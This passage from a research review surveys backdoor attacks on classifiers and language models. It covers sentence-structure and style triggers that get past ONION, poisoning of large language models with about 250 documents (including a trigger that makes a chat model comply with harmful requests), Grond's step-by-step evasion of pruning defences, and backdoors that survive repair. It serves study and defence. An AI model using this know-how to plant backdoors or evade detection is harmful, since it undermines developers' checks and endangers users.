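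ONION lowered the ASR of five attacks by 56 points on average, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. One test used BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, which the victim had then fine-tuned on film reviews. ONION cut the ASR of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 38% in this test. It deleted the trigger word from about three-quarters of the triggered reviews. The attack succeeded on all the reviews that kept the trigger word and on 18% of those that lost it.

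Common-word triggers can still be detected, because a common word in the wrong place is hard to predict. On news articles, the ONION defense cut the attack success rate of a common-word trigger against BERT from 100% to 13%.

### Sentence structure as the trigger

To get past such a check, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used sentence structure as the trigger instead of inserting words. They looked at twenty structures that an automatic paraphrasing program handles well and chose the one that appeared least often in the training set, a subordinate clause followed by a comma and the main clause. The program then rewrote some of the training texts in this form. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".

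In the tests below, the attack poisoned 20% of the training set. The table compares its success rates against BERT, before and after the ONION defense, with those of rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers.

| Trigger | Film reviews (%) | After ONION (%) | Offensive language (%) | After ONION (%) | News topics (%) | After ONION (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 | 40.3 | 100 | 52.7 | 100 | 52.3 |
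| Fixed sentence | 100 | 81.3 | 100 | 58.7 | 100 | 36.6 |
| Sentence structure | 98.2 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.9 | 97.7 |

ONION had almost no effect on the structure trigger, because no single word is out of place. The rewritten reviews had a lower average perplexity than the originals (187 versus 224).

People also had trouble spotting the structure trigger. Annotators read 160 normal reviews and 40 triggered ones and marked those that a machine seemed to have altered. Their F1 score for the triggered reviews, out of 100, was 72.5 for rare words, 86.8 for the fixed sentence and only 9.9 for the structure. But the annotators weren't checking labels, so the test does not show whether they would have noticed a negative review labeled "positive".

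A defender can also paraphrase each incoming text. Translating the reviews into Chinese and back left the structure trigger's ASR at 91.6%, while rewriting them in a very common structure cut it to 62.0%. Both methods are impractical because they lowered BERT's clean accuracy by more than 10 points.

The attack has two drawbacks that the success rates don't reflect. It used far more poisoned data than Dai and Chen's trigger sentence, which succeeded on over 96% of reviews at a poisoning rate of 2%, though against an older network. Qi and colleagues suspect that an abstract feature takes more data to learn. The trigger structure is also common in ordinary English, though it was almost absent from the film reviews, so anyone who begins a sentence with "when" or "if" might set off the backdoor by accident, as can happen when everyday objects are used as triggers in photographs.

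### Writing style and generated sentences

The same group also tried rewriting whole texts in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, poetry, song lyrics or tweets. In *Mind the Style of Text!* (2021), Qi, Chen and colleagues choose the style that the victim's type of model can most easily tell apart from ordinary text, then apply it to the texts to be poisoned with a style-transfer program. The example settings for Bible-style film reviews use a poisoning rate of 20%.

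This is a training-control attack because it adds a term to the loss. While learning the main task, the network is also trained to predict from its internal features whether each training text is poisoned. This strengthens the backdoor, but it should also separate the features of poisoned texts from those of clean ones, and clustering detectors rely on that separation.

The ASR was above 90% in almost all tests on sentiment, hate speech and news topics, even with a defence in place. Without a defence, it was slightly lower than for inserted words and sentences. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) likewise describes structure and style triggers in general as stealthier than trigger words but less effective. Pan, Zhang and colleagues also used writing style as the trigger in an attack called LISM, because inserted words distort the meaning and defences can remove them.

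Text triggers can also be sample-specific. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), the trigger is a sentence that a language model generates to follow each input. The wording differs each time, so a defender can't search for a fixed phrase. Any sentence from the same language model can set off the backdoor, which suggests that the victim's network learns something common to all of that model's output.

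Defenders still test against the older triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, from November 2026, uses rare words, a fixed phrase and the Hidden Killer structure as triggers, and poisons 10% of the texts outside the target class.

### When the label is a response

A language model that writes text has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker chooses a target response instead of a target label. Chen and colleagues had already done this with English-to-German translation, where the trigger made the model add a chosen German phrase. Three types of trigger had an attack success rate above 90% when more than 0.6% of the 4.6 million sentence pairs (about 27,000) were poisoned.

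Large language models train on so much text that poisoning a fixed percentage of it seems impractical. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random tokens.

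The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success as the rise in perplexity when they added the trigger to 300 test prompts. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data, which would be about 600 times as much poisoned text for the largest model.

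Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because it is a simple behaviour that they could measure during the initial training. They leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or taking harmful actions in particular situations, would need more than 250 poisoned documents. The poisoned documents should also be easy to filter out, because their random tokens have a very high perplexity.

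Smaller experiments with other behaviours also support the idea that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters, but they don't support the specific figure of 250. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the trigger's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the ASR.

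It is also unclear how long such backdoors last. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to much larger models means extrapolating.

### Does reasoning reduce backdoor attacks?

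In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), Corallo, Conti and colleagues tested whether having to follow explicit rules could prevent a system from giving the attacker's answer. The "reasoning" is a fixed logic program attached to an image classifier, not the step-by-step text that some language models write before answering.

In one task, the network identifies a handwritten digit and the program adds a given number to it. The attacker can alter training images and final answers, but not the given number or the program. An ordinary network with the same image-processing layers learned to produce the answer directly. These are the results for BadNets with 10% of the training set poisoned:

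| Task | Attacker's answer | Ordinary network, ASR (%) | With logic program, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13 | 99.9 | 10.1 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Multiplication | 13 | 59.9 | 0 |
| Driving | Go forward | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Driving | Go forward and stop | 99.7 | 0 |

The protection depends on which answer the attacker wants. If the trigger makes the network read every digit as 7, the sum is 13 only when the given number is 6, about one time in ten. In multiplication, reading every digit as 0 always gives 0, but no two digits multiply to 13. Corallo and colleagues define an answer's *reachability* as the highest share of inputs for which one misreading can produce it. The success rate, averaged over four attacks, did not exceed this limit for any answer they tested.

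The logic program did not stop the network from learning the trigger. Triggered images formed their own cluster in the network's features even at a poisoning rate of 1%. When any wrong answer counted as a success, BadNets still succeeded on 92.6% of the addition problems, because a misread digit leads to a valid sum.

This is weak evidence about language models that reason in text. The attacker can't control the logic program, which makes some answers impossible. A language model's written reasoning comes from the same weights that the poisoned data changed, and nothing comparable rules out the attacker's response.

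## Is an attack that is hidden in one respect hidden in the others?

Researchers designed most of these attacks to get past one kind of check. WaNet's warp is hard for people to see, for instance, while Adap-Patch keeps its poisoned images from forming a clear cluster in the network's features. In a study published in October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks in the same way to find out whether an attack that does well on one check also does well on the others.

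Seven of the ten are poison-label attacks: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, BppAttack, DFST, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend. Narcissus and Grond are clean-label attacks. DFBA uses no training data and instead edits a trained network so that one unit in each layer passes on the trigger's signal. The main tests used a convolutional network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette. Nine attacks ran at two poisoning rates on each dataset, usually 5% and 0.3%, and DFBA ran once on each, giving 76 backdoored networks. Some tests also covered VGG16, an older convolutional network, and a small vision transformer.

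### One measure for each kind of footprint

No finite set of tests can show that a backdoor is undetectable, because a defender might always try another test. Tajalli and colleagues therefore used 16 measures to look for traces of backdoors in the input, the features and the parameters.

For the input, they calculated the average squared change to a pixel. On CIFAR-10, the results imply a typical change of about 2 brightness levels for BppAttack, 7 for WaNet, 13 for BadNets and 23 for Blend.

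For the features, they used the silhouette score, which is higher when poisoned and clean images are further apart. If a poisoned image's average distance is a from the other poisoned images and b from the clean ones, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so a = 2 and b = 4 give 0.5. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the average score over all images was 0.51 for BadNets and 0.50 for BppAttack.

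For the parameters, the measure was UCLC, an upper limit on each channel's sensitivity calculated from the weights alone. If the limit is 6, changing the channel's input by one unit can change its output by at most 6. The most sensitive channel in a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor had a limit of 6.1, compared with 6.6 for BadNets, 9.4 for BppAttack and 17.8 for DFBA.

BppAttack changes images much less than BadNets does, but its poisoned images stand out just as much in the network's features, and the network it backdoors contains a more unusual channel.

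To combine the measures, Tajalli and colleagues ranked the networks on each dataset from 0 (smallest footprint) to 1 (largest) and averaged the ranks:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Input | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
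| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| WaNet | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFST | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFBA | Finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the input, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. Grond comes closest to having a small footprint in all three, but its input footprint is still near the middle of the range.

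The input column is a poor guide to what people notice. BadNets scores better than Blend there, but Blend scores better when measured by the largest change to any pixel, which on CIFAR-10 is about 207 levels for BadNets and 49 for Blend.

The column also describes test images, and some attackers use a weaker trigger in training. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch typically changes a training image by about 10 levels and a test image by 31. Narcissus changes them by 16 and 46. For these attacks, someone inspecting the training set would therefore see a fainter trigger than the table shows.

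### Do the measures agree?

Tajalli and colleagues tested agreement with rank correlations. Two measures that put the backdoored networks in the same order have a correlation of +1, two that put them in opposite orders have −1, and unrelated ones are near 0. These are the averages, calculated within each dataset:

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 |
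| Features with features | +0.61 |
| Parameters with parameters | +0.50 |
| Input with features | −0.09 |
| Input with parameters | −0.28 |
| Features with parameters | +0.42 |

A small change to the image is therefore almost no help in predicting whether the poisoned images form a cluster. If anything, attacks that change the image less tend to leave slightly larger traces in the model's parameters.

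That last tendency is uncertain. Networks with the same attack resemble one another, so 76 networks give less evidence than 76 unrelated cases would. Tajalli and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole attacks. When they pooled the datasets, the correlation between input and parameter measures was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to +0.07, so it could be zero. The evidence is stronger that measures of the same kind agree more with each other than with measures of another kind. The average gap was 0.50, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62, and it was still 0.35 after they left out three measures calculated from others in the set.

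Part of the negative correlation may come from how one parameter measure, TUP, is calculated. It multiplies a channel's sensitivity limit by the ratio of the channel's response to the trigger in the backdoored network to its response in a clean one. Dividing by the clean network's response is meant to keep a large trigger from counting as a parameter footprint merely because it is large. But this may overcorrect, since a trigger that changes the whole image also produces a large response in the clean network. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the strongest channel's response to the trigger was 8.5 for BppAttack and 6.4 for DFST, but their TUP scores were 21.0 and 3.7. Among pairs of measures from different groups, TUP and the total change to the pixels also disagreed most.

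The study also ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Leaving few traces in one part of the system helped an attack most against defences that examine the same part. For example, measures of an attack's traces in the model's parameters were most closely related to the results of pruning and repair. No single measure predicted the outcome of every defence.

### A failed backdoor looks well hidden

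If a network never learns the trigger, a frog image with the trigger has nearly the same features as one without it, and no channel responds strongly to the trigger. Most feature and parameter measures then show a small footprint, although the attack has failed.

BppAttack on Imagenette is an extreme case. With 5% of the images poisoned, its ASR was 73.6% and the strongest channel response to the trigger was 59.2. With 0.3% poisoned, the ASR was 1.0% and the strongest response was 0.4, the smallest such response in the ResNet18 tests.

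The first four result columns below give the ASR on ResNet18 at the lower poisoning rate. That rate was 0.3%, except for WaNet and BppAttack on CIFAR-10, where it was 2%. The last column is for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10 at 5%. (DFBA has no poisoning rate.)

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) | Imagenette (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 99.8 | 94.0 | 86.7 | 100 |
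| Blend | 94.8 | 88.6 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 99.0 |
| WaNet | 95.3 | 91.7 | 87.9 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
| BppAttack | 69.5 | 88.0 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Adap-Patch | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 23.4 |
| Adap-Blend | 87.9 | 82.0 | 81.6 | 54.4 | 83.5 |
| DFST | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | – |
| Narcissus | 98.9 | 33.1 | 99.0 | 13.6 | 100 |
| Grond | 76.6 | 43.5 | 74.3 | 1.8 | 100 |
| DFBA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |

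BadNets is the most reliable of the five data-only attacks in this table. The exception is Tiny ImageNet, where Narcissus does better. Imagenette is hard at this rate partly because it has only about 9,500 training images, so 0.3% is fewer than 30.

Oddly, Adap-Patch's ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.2% to 30.1% when the share of poisoned images rose from 0.3% to 5%. The cover samples may be the reason. If their number grows along with the poison, the network is trained on many more correctly labelled images with patches and may learn to ignore a patch.

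On the transformer, BadNets kept its ASR of 100%, while WaNet's fell to 22.12% and BppAttack's to 3.47%. The two attacks that failed also appeared well hidden. On a measure of the distance between the features of triggered and clean images, WaNet scored 0.29 and BppAttack 0.02, compared with 2.72 for BadNets. The transformer may not represent well-trained ones, because even without a backdoor it labelled only 80.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.7% for ResNet18.

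To check whether failed attacks had distorted the comparison, Tajalli and colleagues repeated it without the 15 networks whose ASR was below 60%, and then without the 25 below 80%. The same three attacks still had the smallest footprints. But the stricter limit left only one network each for Adap-Patch and Grond, both on CIFAR-10. They therefore retrained each one 14 times, with different random seeds and target labels, and compared the 15 runs of each attack with 28 networks that had BadNets, Blend, WaNet or BppAttack backdoors. Every Adap-Patch run had a lower silhouette score than all 28 networks, and every Grond run had a lower sensitivity limit. The results overlapped on two other measures.

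The repeat test favours Adap-Patch somewhat, because its runs used 0.3% poison and the 28 other networks used 5%. For BadNets, cutting the rate from 5% to 0.3% alone lowered the silhouette score from 0.51 to 0.36. Adap-Patch scored 0.02 in its best run and 0.20 in its worst, so it would probably still be ahead of those four attacks at equal rates. Its lead over Narcissus is less clear. At 0.3% on CIFAR-10, Narcissus had a silhouette score of about −0.01 and an ASR of 98.9%, both better for the attacker than the original Adap-Patch run (0.05 and 92.2%).

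Hiding an attack in the input hardly reduces its success, since BppAttack and DFBA make very small changes to the input and reach success rates close to 100% in their best runs. In the features and parameters, the attacks with the smallest footprints were weaker. The smallest feature footprint was in an Adap-Patch network with a success rate of 41.6%, and the two smallest parameter footprints were in Grond networks with success rates of 76.6% and 92.9%.

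### Comparing attackers with different access

The ten attackers do not all have the same capabilities, and Tajalli and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking. Among the five data-only attacks, BadNets has the smallest input footprint, Adap-Patch the smallest feature footprint and Narcissus the smallest parameter footprint. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, and without it Adap-Blend has the smallest parameter footprint.

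Which footprint matters also depends on what the attacker controls. A cluster among the poisoned images matters little if the user receives only the finished model. But DFBA's enormous parameter footprint is a weakness, because its victim can examine only the altered network.

Of the 16 measures, a defender could compute only the sensitivity limit, which needs just the model. As they stand, the other 15 need the trigger or the poisoned images, which the defender is trying to find, so only an auditor who already knew about the attack could compute them.

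The sensitivity limit varied by about 17% when the same attack was retrained with a different random seed, and the attacks' ranking on it changed from seed to seed. The small difference between BadNets (6.6) and the honest network (6.1) therefore means little. The parameter measures depend on the channels of a convolutional network, so the study has no parameter results for transformers, which have different internal parts.

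### Grond and the search for a quiet network

Grond's small parameter footprint is deliberate. Xu and colleagues designed the attack after finding that other attacks concentrate the backdoor in a few channels, which a defender can remove. The attacker controls the training but leaves all labels correct:

1. Train a substitute network on clean images, and use it to compute one pattern that pushes images towards the target label. No pixel changes by more than 8 levels.
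2. Add the pattern to some training images of the target class.
3. Train the victim's network for one epoch.
4. In each layer, find the channels whose sensitivity limit is far above the layer's average, and replace their weights with the average weights of the layer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until training ends.

Each round removes the channels that react most to the trigger, so the network has to spread its response over many others. Setting the weights to zero in step 4 would be simpler, but training did not converge that way.

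Xu and colleagues compared Grond with twelve other attacks on CIFAR-10. They tested the attacks against four defences that prune suspicious channels and five that fine-tune the network. The table gives the average ASR of some of these attacks after each kind of defence, at a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Attack | No defence (%) | After pruning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 33.9 | 29.8 |
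| Blend | 100 | 39.7 | 62.0 |
| WaNet | 99.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Input-aware | 97.1 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| BppAttack | 99.9 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7 | 66.1 | 33.3 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 84.5 | 64.2 |
| Grond | 98.0 | 91.7 | 93.4 |

WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack were all easier to remove than BadNets, although each was presented as evading older defences. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how clearly these networks' features separate clean images from triggered ones. Another possible reason is that recognising a slight warp requires finely adjusted weights, which almost any disturbance spoils. The success rate of every attack except Grond fell below 60% against at least one of the nine defences.

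However, Grond's attacker has to run the training, which makes the correct labels less of an advantage. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 also means altering half of the target class, although Grond's ASR still averaged about 85% after these defences at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. In the later footprint study, Grond was less effective on Imagenette, with an ASR of 60.2% at a poisoning rate of 5%. Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek worked on both Grond and that study, so it is not an independent check.

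Unusually low sensitivity may also give an attack away. The most sensitive channel in Grond's CIFAR-10 network had a limit of 3.6, well below the 6.1 in the honest network. A defender who knew what to expect from honest training might find such a low value suspicious.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

These footprints and success rates describe the attacker's own trigger. A backdoored network might also respond to patterns that nobody used in training. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched for such *alternative triggers*.

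They start by averaging the network's features over clean images, and then over the same images with the original trigger. The difference between the averages gives a direction d in the features. Moving the features of clean CIFAR-10 images 60% of the way along it, without touching the pixels, raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to 90%. The search then looks for small pixel changes to an image x that maximise

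−loss(x, target label) + β × (φ(x) · d),

where φ(x) stands for the image's features and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards the target label, and the second rewards reaching it by the same route as the original trigger.

Abad and colleagues ran this search on repaired CIFAR-10 networks. One repair method, BAN, fine-tunes the network while adding noise to its units. Another, NAD, trains the network to imitate a clean one. The table gives the ASR of the original and alternative triggers after each repair.

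| Attack | Original, after BAN (%) | Alternative, after BAN (%) | Original, after NAD (%) | Alternative, after NAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blend | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Both repairs reduced the original triggers' success rate to roughly chance level, but the alternative triggers still worked on most images. They often worked even after the defender had fine-tuned the network on correctly labeled images containing the original trigger.

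The alternative triggers are also adversarial examples, which can fool clean networks too, so these results don't establish that the backdoor survived. A search that ignored the features and aimed only for the target label succeeded on 98.2% of images for the BadNets network, with changes of at most 8 levels. Abad and colleagues showed that the original triggers fail on clean networks, but they don't report running the new search on those networks. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 80.9% is due to the backdoor.

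A similar study, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024), did compare repaired networks with networks that had never had a backdoor. It kept the original trigger and computed one small extra change, of at most about 13 levels per pixel, to add to every triggered image. Across four combinations of network and dataset, the attack succeeded on 79.3% of images for repaired networks and 61.7% for networks that had never had a backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 network, the figures were 93.9% and 85.0%. The old backdoor seems to leave a weakness, but most of the success on CIFAR-10 would have been possible without a backdoor.

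Retraining gives clearer evidence that repaired networks keep some of what they learned about the trigger. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired networks for five more epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of them poisoned. Clean networks did not learn the backdoor from so little data, but the repaired ones relearned it quickly. The ASR returned to about 82% on average for networks repaired with one leading defence and 85% for those repaired with another.

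The exception was a network repaired using the real trigger with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, its average ASR was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the retraining. Repairs that used a reconstructed trigger were less resistant to the retraining. The real-trigger result does not necessarily contradict the alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues found after the same kind of repair. Min and colleagues tested whether the network could easily relearn the original backdoor, while the pixel search looked for any trigger that produced the target label.

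The best evidence that alternative triggers are specific to backdoored networks comes from an older study with patches, *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020). It assumes an outsider who has the model but neither the trigger nor the training data. The outsider adds a noise-removing step to the network, which makes its adversarial examples easier for a person to interpret, then crops patches of unusual colour from those examples to use as new triggers. On a BadNets network with five ImageNet classes, the best new trigger succeeded on 89.2% of images, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's own trigger.

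Patches made in the same way seldom fooled clean networks. In a test, patches made by volunteers who knew some machine learning but were new to backdoors fooled backdoored networks on 97% of images and clean networks on 6%. The method needs a patch trigger, so it does not directly extend to triggers that warp the image or change its colour depth.

An attacker who designs a secret trigger may therefore give other people a way to control the model. Using a different trigger for every image does not necessarily prevent this, because the network may treat very different patterns alike. The input-aware attack was harder to exploit, though. The search that ignored features, with its limit of 8 levels, succeeded on only 22.3% of CIFAR-10 images for that network, compared with at least 97% for BadNets, Blend and WaNet. The attack's cross-trigger mode teaches the network to ignore triggers made for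 other images, which may also make it less sensitive to pixel changes in general.

A defender can detect a backdoor by finding a pattern that differs from the real trigger, but repairing the network is harder. Neural Cleanse, for example, judged its repair by the success rate of the original trigger, and a low rate on that test doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. The problem affects much of the field, since nearly 60% of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed in 2025 deal with finished models.

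Min and colleagues found that ordinary repairs leave the network's weights too close to those of the backdoored version. When they mixed the two sets of weights, the backdoor began to return once the backdoored weights made up about half of the mix. After a repair with the real trigger, it returned only when they made up more than 80%. Their method uses reconstructed triggers, but it calculates each correction at a point partway back towards the backdoored network, which pushes the repaired network further away. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the average ASR after retraining was 4.6%, and the repair lowered benign accuracy by about two points.
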